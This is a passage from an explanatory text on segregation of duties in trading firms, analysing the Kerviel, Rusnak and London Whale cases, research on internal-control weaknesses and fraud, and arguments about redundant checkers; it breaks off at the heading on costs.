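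The measure best supported by the Kerviel case is closer supervision in a trader's first years, and a bank can apply it to every new trader, whatever their background. In July 2005, six months after Kerviel started trading, his manager discovered that he was holding about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz overnight without an offsetting trade. The manager reprimanded him informally but did not find the fictitious trades Kerviel was using to hide the position, which were among the first he entered.

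## What happens when passwords and access rights ignore the separation?

When a settlement clerk becomes a trader, the organisation chart changes at once, but the clerk's access rights do not change with it. Each of the firm's computer systems has its own list of users and their access rights, which determine what each user can see, enter, change or approve. If the new trader's log-in can still release margin payments, the trader can buy 100 futures and pay the €100,000 margin call alone.

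People who change jobs within a firm often keep their old access rights. A trader who cannot open the order screen will complain quickly, but hardly anyone reports having more access than they need. Each move therefore tends to add rights without removing any, and someone who has worked in three departments may hold the rights of all three.

Sometimes the software never restricted who could enter a record. A firm may have a rule that only operations staff enter a certain kind of record, while its system accepts one from anyone on the trading floor. This can be hard to fix. PwC traced part of the weakness in Société Générale's computer security to the design of its applications, some of which were about ten years old.

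Colleagues may share a password, or a whole team may use a generic account such as "settlements". The maker-checker rule requires one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, but the software can only check for two log-ins. Someone who knows both passwords can enter a payment under one name, log out, and approve it under the other. The system's log will then show the wrong person, which makes the payment harder to investigate.

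Investigations into Jérôme Kerviel's fraud point mainly to access rights that the bank had never restricted, although the fraud is often blamed on stolen passwords and leftover back-office access.

### Where the stolen passwords came from

The story that Kerviel stole passwords began with Société Générale's note of January 27, 2008, which said he had "misappropriated the IT access codes belonging to operators" to cancel certain trades. InformationWeek's *Rogue Trader Stole Passwords To Dodge Risk Controls, French Bank Says* expanded this into a claim that stolen passwords had let him enter his false deals and bypass security. Expatica, a news site, reported that police were investigating whether he had stolen computer codes. The bank's note did not say that he had kept any access from his middle-office years, though it could easily have given that impression.

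In early February the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, sent the prime minister a report on the affair, the *Rapport au Premier ministre concernant les enseignements à tirer des événements* (2008). It listed the protection of access codes among the points that the bank supervisor might investigate. The report drew partly on the bank's own note and warned that nobody had yet had a chance to contest its facts, so it was not independent support for the bank's claim.

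A task force inside the investment bank had found seven suspected cases of unwarranted access. But in interim findings, published on February 20 with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), the inspectors said that the task force had misread its data and that none of the seven cases had been proven. They were still investigating whether Kerviel had used other people's identities. In their final report of May 20, they said they had not detected any use of another employee's ID without that person's knowledge.

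That wording leaves open the possibility that a colleague lent Kerviel a log-in. The inspectors had searched for deals made under his own ID or from his computers, but they could not question his trading assistant.

The courts convicted Kerviel of fraudulently entering data into a computer system, among other offences, but not of stealing passwords. As the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) set it out, the data-entry charge consisted of fictitious trades, pairs of trades at false prices, and provisions entered during the month. It did not mention anyone else's access codes. The Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for such cases, described the criminal part of the judgment as final.

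The best account of what Kerviel could do with his own log-in is the July 3, 2008, decision of the bank's supervisor, the Commission bancaire, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). Traders on his desk had very wide rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's system. The bank already had a project to stop traders entering trades, but did not plan to extend it to this desk until 2008. The supervisor concluded that this delay had allowed Kerviel to create, change and delete the fictitious trades. It reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million for this and other failings. According to Lagarde's report, the maximum for the largest banks was €5 million.

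PwC had written in May that the fraud did not result from flaws in the information systems. This can be reconciled with the supervisor's description, because the software did what its designers intended and Kerviel did not have to break into it. But a system that lets traders delete their own trades is flawed if the bank wants to separate trading from record-keeping, so the supervisor's description is more useful. PwC also said that it had not audited the bank's computer security.

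### How a provision hid a profit

At Société Générale, a provision was meant to adjust a valuation when the bank's pricing model was wrong. If the model valued a batch of warrants at €10.2 million and staff thought €10 million more accurate, a trading assistant could enter a provision of minus €200,000. The bank reserved this task for assistants, but its inspectors found that the software also let traders enter provisions.

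Suppose Kerviel's hidden futures have gained €345 million and his permitted business €50,000. A provision of minus €345 million leaves a believable profit of €50,000 on the report. A provision has no counterparty, so there is nothing to confirm or settle, and catching it depends on somebody asking why the model needs such a large correction.

At Société Générale, accountants checked provisions only at the end of the month. The bank had once checked them daily, but according to the Commission bancaire it dropped the daily check in 2006, after automating the monthly one. On November 7, 2007, a provision of €345.4 million went into the system. Another of €527.9 million replaced it the next day and was gone by November 9, so an accountant checking at the end of November would have found neither.

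Kerviel needed another way to hide a profit that lasted beyond the end of the month. At the end of December, he was hiding a real profit of about €1.5 billion with fictitious forwards, private contracts similar to futures, that showed a false loss of about €1.47 billion. On January 9, after the risk department's alert, he cancelled them. This would have exposed the profit, so he asked his assistant to enter a provision the next morning. The provision averaged €1.486 billion until January 18, and the next month-end check was almost two weeks away when the bank caught him.

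It is less clear who entered the other provisions. The inspectors identified nine fraudulent ones, seven of which also appear in their list of entries under the assistant's ID. The remaining two, for €74.5 million and €343.5 million, do not, so Kerviel presumably entered them himself. The inspectors' timetable records Kerviel's request for the January provision, which suggests that the assistant entered that one. For the other six, the ID alone cannot show whether the assistant typed the figures or let Kerviel use his log-in. No court found the assistant to be an accomplice.

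Barring traders from entering provisions would therefore have blocked at most two of the nine. The other seven came from an account with permission to enter them, and the Commission bancaire found that the assistants in this case were not independent enough of the traders. A size limit would have worked better. Legitimate provisions rarely exceeded €1 million, so the bank could have required someone outside the desk to approve anything larger. All nine would then have needed outside approval, and very little legitimate work would have been delayed.

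### Passwords that several people can use

Some staff at Société Générale could log on to applications automatically through passwords stored in spreadsheets. Anyone able to open or copy such a spreadsheet might have been able to act under someone else's name without learning the password. PwC listed this as a weakness to remove but did not suggest that Kerviel had exploited it. The bank planned to end the practice in its equities division by the end of 2008.

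A well-known case of alleged password sharing involved payments rather than trading. In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a Mumbai branch. It said that staff had sent unauthorised guarantees to other banks through SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages, without recording them in its main accounting system. Indian newspapers also reported investigators' allegation, which is not a court finding, that a branch official had given SWIFT passwords to people working for the customer who benefited.

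If the allegation is true, outsiders could have sent messages that appeared to come from authorised staff. Even with perfect control of passwords, two dishonest employees, each using their own log-in, could still have sent a guarantee that never appeared in the accounts. The bank could have found such guarantees by comparing the messages it sent each day with its own books, even without knowing who had typed the messages.

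Most password sharing probably begins without bad intent. For example, a payment is due at five o'clock, the only person who can approve it is out of the office, and a colleague uses that person's password. Staff will soon ignore a ban on sharing unless the firm gives them another way to make the payment.

### Remedies and their limits

After the fraud, Société Générale put stronger identification, including biometrics, at the top of its published list of remedies. That remedy fit the story of stolen passwords better than it fit what the inspectors later found. Biometrics can confirm that Kerviel is using his own account, but cannot stop him from misusing its access rights. They can make accounts harder to share if staff cooperate. In April 2008 PwC examined a trial in the middle office that served Kerviel's old desk. Some employees did not have the equipment, and others had left their biometric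 cards in open areas. PwC called the trial a pilot rather than a genuine control.

Removing unnecessary rights addresses the problem more directly, but it can be slow. The bank wanted to stop front-office staff from changing records in three middle-office applications. Three months after the fraud, it had finished one. The second needed new programming before work could start, and PwC found numerous exceptions in the third. The bank expected to finish in June 2009, about 17 months after it discovered Kerviel's positions.

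The bank was also introducing regular password changes. By the end of April 2008 it had done this for a quarter of the applications it had initially chosen, and it aimed to finish by the end of the year. Frequent changes can weaken security if people have to remember a dozen passwords, because they start writing them down. The bank sensibly planned to reduce the number each person needed and to provide secure software for storing them.

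Many firms ask managers to confirm periodically that their staff still need their access rights. A manager with 40 staff who have 60 rights each would face 2,400 decisions, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at ten seconds each. A busy manager will probably approve the whole list. A list of only new rights and conflicting combinations is more likely to get careful attention. Société Générale planned to begin with about 50 high-priority applications. Lagarde's report also recommended that senior management approve banks' access procedures, which gives the work some authority but doesn't ensure that managers read the list.

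Someone who changes jobs the day after a review can also keep their old rights until the next one. Automatic removal prevents this by cancelling those rights as soon as the transfer appears in the personnel records. It works best with standard profiles, which give everyone in the same job the same rights. PwC described plans for both at Société Générale and considered the overhaul of access rights ambitious.

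Automatic removal of access rights does not help when someone's duties change but their job title stays the same, as when Kerviel approved his own monthly results. The bank's written procedures allowed a manager to delegate the daily approval of results to the trader who had made the trades, so even software that enforced those procedures perfectly could have let traders approve their own results.

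Software can prevent one user from holding two conflicting rights, such as entering a payment and approving it. This works well within a single system. Across several systems, the firm has to link every account to the person who uses it, or the software will miss conflicting rights that an employee holds through separate accounts. The software also cannot detect when someone logs in with another person's password.

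Somebody has to be able to repair a failed payment at night. Some firms keep a powerful shared password for such emergencies, but then cannot tell who used it. It is safer to give a named person extra access rights for a few hours, record everything they do, and have someone from another team review the record the next day. If the same team needs emergency access every week, the firm should treat it as ordinary access and divide the duties properly.

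Société Générale also planned to check afterwards whether each user had worked from the expected computer, starting with about 30 applications by the end of 2008. Such a check might have helped the inspectors work out who entered provisions under the assistant's ID, which they could not settle. An entry made from Kerviel's computer would have suggested that he had borrowed the log-in, but the check would not have detected him using the assistant's computer.

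## Who checks the value of a position that only the trader understands?

Staff can confirm that a trade exists by asking the exchange or the counterparty, but they may have nobody to ask what it is worth. When a contract rarely changes hands, the trader often has the best idea of its price, because the trader talks to other dealers every day and may have made the most recent trade. But the trader also has the strongest reason to exaggerate the value.

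This makes valuation the hardest duty to separate. The trader is the bank's best source of information about the position, but if the bank simply accepted the trader's figure, it would never find a hidden loss like the €80,000 in the earlier example of a private contract. Banks usually compromise by having the trader value (or "mark") the position each day and someone else test the mark, often at the end of the month.

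### How independent price verification works

Independent price verification means checking the trader's valuation against prices the trader did not supply. Suppose a position gains $1 million for every basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) the price rises. Other dealers offer to buy at 100 and sell at 104, and the trader values the position at 104.

The checker first collects outside prices for the same time as the mark. A recent trade between two unconnected firms is the best evidence. Without one, the checker can use brokers' quotes or a pricing service that gathers valuations from many banks. Here the checker has only the quotes, so takes their midpoint, 102.

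The mark is two basis points above the midpoint, a difference of $2 million. Two honest people will rarely value an illiquid contract identically, so the bank ignores differences within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is one basis point either side of the midpoint, any mark from 101 to 103 passes and 104 fails.

The checker then asks the trader to explain. The trader may have a good answer, such as a trade that morning at 104, which the checker can confirm with the firm on the other side. If the checker and the trader still disagree, the dispute should go to someone senior whose pay does not depend on the desk.

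Finally, somebody has to change the mark. Moving it to the midpoint reduces the desk's profit by $2 million. Moving it only to 103, the edge of the tolerance, reduces the profit by $1 million and leaves the other $1 million in the trader's results.

### How small differences add up

If the bank had set its tolerance at the full width of the quotes, the mark of 104 and the extra $2 million would both have passed. The trader might not even have broken an accounting rule, because US standards require the price between the bid and the offer that best represents fair value, and allow the midpoint as a practical shortcut. But a seller would find buyers at 100, so a mark of 104 is hard to defend for long.

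Suppose the desk has 20 such positions and the trader marks all of them at the favourable edge. The desk is then overvalued by $40 million, but a checker who tests each position separately finds nothing wrong. Adding up the differences would expose the pattern. If honest marks were equally likely to be two basis points too high or too low, independently for each position, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be within about $9 million of zero ($2 million × √20). The chance of all 20 errors favouring the trader would be about one in a million.

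Marking at the edge can hide a loss only once, because profit is the change in value from one report to the next. Suppose the trader starts with honest marks at 102, and the quotes then fall to 96 bid and 100 offered. The true loss on the 20 positions is $80 million, but by moving every mark to the new offer of 100, the trader reports only $40 million. If the quotes fall another four points, the marks must also fall four points to stay within them. The trader then has to report all of the second $80 million loss, and the hidden loss stays at $40 million.

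A trader who needs to hide more has to mark outside the quotes, find a broker with a more favorable quote, or hold larger positions, where two basis points are worth more.

### Allfirst took the trader's word for public prices

Exchange rates between major currencies are among the easiest prices to check because many sources publish them all day. Yet Allfirst, the American bank that John Rusnak defrauded, checked his daily positions with exchange rates that he supplied. According to WatersTechnology's *Allfirst's Rusnak Manipulated Reuters Data*, he altered the rates to distort the profitability of his trades.

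Suppose, with invented figures, that Rusnak held ¥10 billion and the true rate was 120 yen to the dollar, making the position worth $83.3 million. If he gave the back office a rate of 115, it would value the position at $87.0 million, matching his own figure, and the $3.6 million error would look like a verified profit. Rusnak's bonus was 30% of his net trading profits above five times his salary, so above that threshold each extra $1 million of reported profit could earn him $300,000.

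The bank's check on risk had the same weakness, according to Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, who investigated the losses (*Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks*, 2002). Allfirst limited Rusnak's "value at risk", an estimate of how much a position might lose, to $1.55 million. Its model simulated 1,000 sets of market rates and took the tenth-worst result. An employee in risk control was supposed to check the figure independently, but her spreadsheet drew information from Rusnak's computer. That information included trades he claimed to have made late in the day, which made his open position look smaller. He used such trades on 52 of the 58 days sampled.

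The trader invented these late trades and did not enter them in the bank's trading system, which anyone could have discovered by checking the next day's records. The model may have been sound, but that helped little because the trader chose its inputs.

Some knowledge of valuation might also have exposed the fictitious options that Rusnak used to hide his losses. He typically entered them in pairs, claiming to have sold an option that expired the same day and bought a matching one, at exactly the same price, that expired about a month later. Real options with such different expiry dates should have had different prices. The one-day options were also supposedly very valuable to their owners, yet the owners always let them expire unused. The back office often failed to confirm these trades with the Asian banks named in them, which the investigators considered the most serious lapse. But even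 without confirmation, a person who priced the two options separately would have had good reason to doubt them.

### JPMorgan's two-person valuation group

The Chief Investment Office at JPMorgan, the largest bank in the United States, invested deposits that the bank did not need for lending. Its London staff ran a portfolio of credit derivatives that lost $6.2 billion in 2012, which became known as the "London Whale" affair. The FCA, the successor to the FSA, published its findings in September 2013 and fined the bank £137.6 million.

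Much of the portfolio consisted of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. An index of such swaps covers many companies at once. The traders had sold protection on one North American index in particular, so they gained when its price fell, and the lower end of the quotes favoured them. By late February 2012, each basis point on that index was worth about $35 million to them, compared with $1 million in the example.

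Since 2007, the portfolio's managers had told the traders to estimate what a position was worth and not necessarily use the midpoint between the bid and ask prices. They described taking the midpoint as "pressing F9 like a monkey". In January 2012 the traders' marks were still at or near the midpoint, but as losses grew in February and March, they moved them towards the favourable edge of the range. For a week in March they also kept a spreadsheet of the gap between their marks and their own estimate of midpoint prices. The gap was $203 million on March 12 and $498 million on March 16, when they reported a loss of $4 million.

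The valuation control group was supposed to catch this at the end of each month. It had two members, one of whom was responsible for every portfolio except the Asian one. He had once traded interest-rate derivatives, but had no formal training in valuation control. He wrote the group's procedures himself and copied the data for each position into a spreadsheet by hand. Between December 2011 and March 2012, the group's managers heard several times that it needed more people, but no money was available.

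The group obtained index prices from Markit, an outside pricing service. If the traders disliked a price, they could send extra quotes from brokers, and the group could use one of those instead. It did not accept every quote automatically, but the British regulator saw no evidence that it ever asked why the traders' quotes were better than its own. For the February check, it used March 1 prices supplied by the traders, which were the most favourable available. The traders' extra quotes helped shrink the difference between their marks and the group's prices from at least $31 million to $11 million.

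The group's tolerance for price differences also failed as a check. Until March it had no written thresholds and in effect judged each difference by eye. After internal auditors criticised this, it wrote some down but often made them too wide. It allowed prices to differ from the midpoint by the full bid-offer spread, when half the spread would have reached the bid or the offer. With quotes of 100 and 104, for example, this method would accept anything from 98 to 106, including prices that no dealer had quoted. For the North American index, the group used a threshold of 4.00, while internal auditors thought 0.75 appropriate. If those figures are in basis points, as the index's price is, then at the end-of-February value of $37.3 million per basis point the group's threshold allowed an error of roughly $149 million, compared with about $28 million under the auditors' threshold.

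When a mark fell outside the threshold, the group moved it only as far as the threshold. Its adjustment for the whole portfolio at the end of March was $17 million. Several other teams at the bank measured the same marks in April and May.

| Measure of the traders' overvaluation at the end of March 2012 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Adjustment that the control group made | $17 million |
| Adjustment with correctly applied thresholds, according to internal audit | $307 million |
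| Gap to the control group's own midpoint prices, after correction of an error | $512 million |
| Gap to internal audit's valuation | $568 million |
| Gap to the valuation by the investment bank's control group | $767 million |

In July JPMorgan reduced its reported first-quarter net income by $459 million. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank's senior managers had learned from internal reviews that the valuation group was "woefully ineffective" and not independent enough of the traders.

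### Data, expertise and authority

A checker first needs prices that the trader cannot choose or alter. Allfirst could have got these from any ordinary source of exchange rates. JPMorgan had outside prices but let the traders replace them. It also had a second source, Totem, for the more complex contracts, but Totem's prices arrived on the third business day of the month, after the control group's deadline. That deadline seems hard to justify for March, because Totem's prices were due in the first week of April and the bank did not announce its results until April 13.

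Even a published price can depend on the trader if the trader is large enough. On February 29 the JPMorgan traders sold about $7.2 billion of protection on the North American index, about 15% of the market's trading in it that month. They told their managers that prices had moved against them at the month-end, "although we could limit the damage". The price recorded by Bloomberg fell by 4.47 basis points between February 24 and 29, which reduced the portfolio's losses by about $155 million. The British regulator concluded that the traders did part of this trading partly to limit the damage, but did not establish how much of the fall that trading caused. When a desk accounts for so much of a market, the checker should find out who made the trades behind a price before relying on it.

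Expertise matters because a trader can nearly always offer a plausible reason for an odd price. JPMorgan already had that expertise in its investment bank, which traded the same products and had its own valuation group. A 2006 document approving the London portfolio had called for the office to take account of the investment bank's valuations, but the control group did not do so. In March one of the portfolio's managers warned that settling some trades with the investment bank would cause a permanent loss of about $350 million, because the two sides would have to agree on a price. The warning should have prompted someone to ask why two parts of the same bank valued the same contracts so differently, but senior managers attributed it to the traders' paranoia about the investment bank.

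The man who checked the portfolio was aware of the problem. While testing the March marks, the control group told its managers that the marks had moved to the favourable end of the quotes. Nobody in finance or valuation control ordered extra scrutiny before the bank announced its results. The group also proposed an adjustment to one position that month, but the portfolio's managers objected that volatile markets had made the outside prices unreliable. The group then changed the threshold so that the position needed no adjustment.

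A checker in that position can disagree with the desk but cannot enforce a correction. One trader thought that accepting the group's adjustments was not "the way things worked at CIO". At UBS, too, a junior product controller had let Kweku Adoboli's requests through without adequately challenging them. At Allfirst, the bank's treasurer was responsible for both profitable trading and the controls on it, and the manager who ran the trading side tried to have the risk assessment staff send him all their questions about Rusnak.

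Authority does little to help reviewers who get their facts from the trading desk. JPMorgan's corporate controller had far more standing than a two-person team in London, and the controller's office reviewed the March marks before the bank filed its accounts on May 10. But it relied heavily on the traders' explanations and the control group's calculations. The day before the filing, somebody found plus signs that should have been minus signs in a few cells of the group's spreadsheet. Correcting them raised the gap between the marks and midpoint prices from $275 million to $512 million. The controller's office hesitated, then decided it didn't need to do more work and concluded that the marks complied with accounting standards.

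### When the outside price is wrong

Traders reply, with some justification, that outside checkers can be badly wrong about illiquid prices. A broker's quote is often only indicative, so the broker may refuse to trade at it. A pricing service that averages many banks' valuations may be averaging guesses. In a fast market, the last price of the day can be out of date within minutes. JPMorgan's control group believed that the next morning's opening prices could better show where a volatile market had closed, which is sometimes true.

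The bank's own reviews also support the objection up to a point. Three sets of prices put the overvaluation at $512 million, $568 million and $767 million, a range of $255 million for the same portfolio on the same date. But all three showed that the portfolio was overvalued, and even the smallest figure was 30 times the adjustment that the control group made. Uncertainty about the right price could explain why the checkers disagreed with each other, but not why the traders' marks moved steadily in their own favour as their losses grew, or why their private spreadsheet recorded a gap of nearly half a billion dollars.

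Outside prices can also overstate the value of a trader's position. The midpoint between bid and ask prices is a reasonable estimate for a position of ordinary size, but nobody could have sold the London portfolio at midpoint prices. Early in the year, senior managers had heard that unwinding 35% of it would incur an estimated $516 million in trading costs. A checker who relied on quotes for small trades might therefore have valued the portfolio too highly.

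The firms on the other side of the contracts provided a better test, because they had money at stake. Parties to private derivatives often exchange collateral as values change, so each has to calculate what the other owes. By April 20, 2012, JPMorgan was in 14 collateral disputes in which its London office had valued positions more favourably than the counterparty. A counterparty can be biased too, since it gains from the opposite error. But one said that it accepted the investment bank's valuations of credit derivatives and disputed only those of the Chief Investment Office, which made it much harder to blame the counterparty's methods.

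A bank can still allow that the trader may be right. It can choose its price sources and the time of day it takes prices before anyone knows which choice will help the desk, and require the trader to argue for any exception in writing. If the next morning's prices are better in a volatile market, the bank should also use them in months when they increase the loss. Senior managers should see the disputed amount beside the reported profit, so that they can distinguish a desk earning $10 million with $40 million in dispute from one whose $10 million is undisputed. The bank can also compare later sale prices with the trader's marks, because a trader who consistently sells positions for less than their last mark has probably been marking them too high.

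When JPMorgan's new managers took over the portfolio in late April 2012, they began marking positions mechanically to a benchmark midpoint. This method ignores what the traders know about a particular contract, so the price will sometimes be less accurate, but the traders can no longer move the mark when they are losing money.

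## How well does separation of duties work, and what does it cost?

The well-known cases, at Barings, Société Générale, UBS, Macquarie, Allfirst and JPMorgan, all involved trading losses. When a settlement clerk catches a fictitious trade an hour after a trader enters it, there is no scandal and probably no published report. The well-known cases therefore show how separation fails, but not how often. If 100 traders tried to hide a loss and operations staff caught 95 of them within a week, the public would hear about at most the other five, and might conclude from them that the controls don't work.

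Firms also keep quiet about many of the frauds they find. Ed Doyle of Norkom, a software company, said in *Trading with restraint*, a magazine's roundtable after Jérôme Kerviel's losses, that 90% of "unsanctioned" trading losses never become public. He gave no data, and his company sold systems for detecting such losses. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives better figures, but for fraud by employees in general. Victims did not refer 46% of the cases to the police, and 35% of those victims, or roughly one in six of all cases, gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

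Ideally, researchers would compare the number of frauds at firms that separate duties with the number at similar firms that do not. The closest research uses American companies' disclosures about their own controls.

### Weak controls and later fraud

Since 2004, auditors of the larger US public companies have had to give an opinion on each company's internal controls as well as its accounts. They must report any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could get through. Poor separation of duties is a common one. The Journal of Accountancy counted 94 companies with this problem in the first year (15.7% of those with ineffective controls) and 60 in the second (14.9%), though its category also included other faults in the design of controls. In 2024, 8% of 3,502 annual reports disclosed a material weakness, and poor separation of duties was still among the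 five most common causes, according to *Internal Controls* (2025).

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested whether auditors' reports of weak controls predict fraud. They collected 14,093 auditors' opinions from 2004 to 2007, each covering one company for one year, and looked for accounting frauds revealed in the three years after each opinion. They then paired 1,406 opinions that reported a weakness with 1,406 that reported none, matching the companies on size, losses, mergers and other traits. Fraud later emerged in 2.49% of the first group and 0.92% of the second, or about 35 cases against 13.

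Donelson and colleagues concluded that weak controls give managers an opportunity to commit fraud. The weaknesses predicted frauds that were already under way but not frauds that began later. If careless or dishonest managers simply tolerated weak controls and also committed fraud, the weaknesses should have predicted both.

The result is less encouraging for separation of duties in particular. "Entity-level" weaknesses, which affect the whole company, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one account or process had no significant link to it. The list of entity-level weaknesses includes a poor internal audit department and accountants who lack the necessary skills, but not poor separation of duties. A company with only that weakness would therefore fall into the group with no significant link to fraud.

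This evidence does not justify letting traders settle their own trades. Over 90% of the fraud cases named the chief executive or the finance chief, who can order a false entry even if they lack the permissions to make it themselves. A trader hiding a loss from such executives is in a very different position. The process-weakness category also combines poor separation of duties with many unrelated faults.

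Auditors' reports are an imperfect measure of weak controls, too. Global Compliance News described a study of 659 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Only 134 had disclosed a material weakness beforehand, and another 314 disclosed one only when they announced the correction. According to the American Accounting Association's (2017) summary of the published version of the fraud study, auditors had reported a weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds, while the other 91 happened at companies whose controls had apparently passed.

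### What fraud examiners see

ACFE's survey covers ordinary employees as well as executives. Each examiner described the largest fraud case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey collected 2,402 usable cases, including 431 in banking and financial services. When asked for the main weakness behind the fraud, 33% of examiners chose a lack of internal controls, 19% chose someone overriding existing controls, and 18% chose a lack of management review.

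ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. These include compulsory leave, which the survey combines with job rotation and which is closely related to segregation of duties, but not segregation of duties itself. The median loss was $65,000 at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation and $128,000 at those without, and the typical fraud lasted eight months instead of twelve.

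These comparisons probably exaggerate what the controls achieve. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, including employee support programmes, where the median loss was 36% lower, compared with 33% for an external audit of the accounts. Support programmes may help a few people with money troubles, but more likely, well-run organisations tend to have both support programmes and smaller frauds. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the figures cannot show how many frauds a control prevented.

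### Accomplices and managers

Critics of separation point out that two people can agree to defeat it. In ACFE's survey, 49% of the frauds involved more than one person, and the losses were much larger:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Separation may explain part of this pattern by limiting what one person can steal alone. But large thefts may also need more people, and the survey has no record of people who looked for an accomplice and gave up. Some accomplices were suppliers or customers, and the median loss was higher with either group than with fellow employees. In a trading firm, a friendly broker who supplies a false price could do similar damage without anyone in operations being dishonest.

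Under separation of duties, a fraudster who needs help has to ask for it, and the person asked may report them. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as any other method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their reports exposed almost a quarter of all the frauds. How often a clerk would report a trader depends on who controls the clerk's pay and promotion.

Separation of duties works less well against managers, because they can tell a clerk to make the entry. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for ordinary employees. Donelson and colleagues quote Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PwC, who said that once executive management is involved, "there is little your control system can do".

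Their own results suggest he was too pessimistic, since company-wide weaknesses did predict fraud by top managers. It is less clear which company-wide controls matter. When they tested each type of weakness separately, only two predicted fraud: problems with subsidiaries or related parties, and problems with staff ethics or compliance. They warned against reading much into this because some types were rare; auditors had reported an inadequate audit committee only 17 times.

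A practical remedy for a trading firm is to let control staff take concerns to someone senior to the desk's manager. This protects the firm if the head of trading is hiding a loss, but does little if the chief executive is.

### When extra checkers rely on each other

Adding a second checker may not make a firm better at catching fraud. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar concern about the protection of nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why more guards might make a plant less secure. An added guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may make less effort when they expect others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And a plant's managers may take more risks because they feel better protected.

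Separating duties could also create risks in a bank. Each additional employee with access to the payment system could misuse it. A product controller might not call the exchange, assuming that operations already has. Managers might give a desk larger limits because three departments are watching it.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people slacken as colleagues are added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one assumption in Sagan's example of shirking. Applied to fraud checks, the example starts with one checker who has a 75% chance of catching a fraud. Each added checker makes all of them less effective, but they otherwise succeed or fail independently. The table gives the chance that at least one checker catches the fraud.

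| Checkers | Each addition costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each addition cuts everyone's chance by 15% | Each addition cuts everyone's chance by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column of results is Sagan's version, in which six checkers are useless. Bunn thought the other versions more plausible, since experienced organisations employ many guards and presumably believe they achieve something. But neither Bunn nor Sagan had data on the real rate of shirking. A later computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent without showing how lazy real guards or clerks become.

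In all three versions, a second checker helps, but further checkers add much less. Bunn also noted that a firm needs more than a very small team to require two people for critical tasks.

Sagan's argument applies best to people who do the same job. In a trading firm, the employee who pays margin calls and the one who reconciles positions have different tasks and evidence, so neither can easily leave the work to the other. Separation can still fail when one team skips its own check because another team does one, as happened at Macquarie. A firm can reduce this risk by requiring one named person to obtain and attach the outside evidence for each type of trade.

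### Split controls at Société Générale

Separation can also leave each department with too little information to recognise a fraud. PwC found that Société Générale had split its controls between several units, sometimes across departments, which made it hard for anyone to get an overview. The bank had no systematic way to combine warnings and pass them to someone senior. A group directive required staff to check that a desk's risks, results and positions were consistent with one another, but nobody did this for Kerviel's desk.

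This objection is stronger than the one about shirking, because a documented case supports it. Most of the 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades looked like isolated booking errors to the people who handled them. Bruno Piers de Ravenschoot of Actimize, which sold software for combining such alerts, argued in the 2008 roundtable that a central system would have exposed Kerviel very early. That may be optimistic, since someone would still have had to reject Kerviel's explanations. But 74 alerts about one trader would have been much harder to dismiss than a single alert.

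The bank planned to create a Product Control Group that would take over tasks from seven units in the risk, operations and finance departments. It would calculate the desks' profits independently and check that they made sense given the trades. PwC supported the plan, but warned that the group would need to balance processing trades with controlling them, particularly when trading was busy. Merging the units would also let one weak manager undermine checks that used to belong to seven teams. The bank therefore still needed people outside the group to make payments and audit the group's work.

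### Closer links or stronger walls?

After Kerviel's losses, the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, called on banks to reinforce the "Chinese walls" between the front, middle and back offices, according to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*. Some firms drew a lesson that seems to conflict with hers and tried to connect these offices. *Firms heed Kerviel lesson by linking front and back offices* reported that 88% of respondents to a survey had moved to close the gap between front and back office. This figure is a poor estimate for the whole industry because the respondents sat on an advisory board of Omgeo, a company that sold services for processing trades, and the article did not give the number of respondents.

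The two approaches are compatible if the firm separates permission to read a record from permission to change it. The formal rule that a fraud should need at least k people counts only the permissions required for the fraud. Letting everyone read the clearing house's statement does not let anyone trade, book, pay or reconcile, so a fraud still needs at least k people. But more people might notice that a desk with no recorded position has to pay €100,000.

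For the 100 futures, a firm could arrange access like this:

| Record | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The booked trade | The trader enters it; operations must approve any later change | The desk and all control teams |
| The clearing house's statement | Nobody in the firm | The desk and all control teams |
| The margin payment | One back-office employee enters it and another approves it | The desk and all control teams |
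| An unexplained break | The trader can add a comment; only operations can close it, with outside evidence attached | The desk, all control teams and senior managers |
| The thresholds and timing of surveillance | The surveillance team | Control staff who need them, but not the trader |

The last row is an exception to open access, because traders who know the details of the checks can avoid them, as Travis Klein did. Everything else can share one reference number, so an employee who opens the margin payment can also see the trade, the break and the trader's explanation.

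The firm should load the clearing house's data directly into the shared system and keep it separate from the trader's entries. Otherwise every department could see the same false record.

### Paying for it

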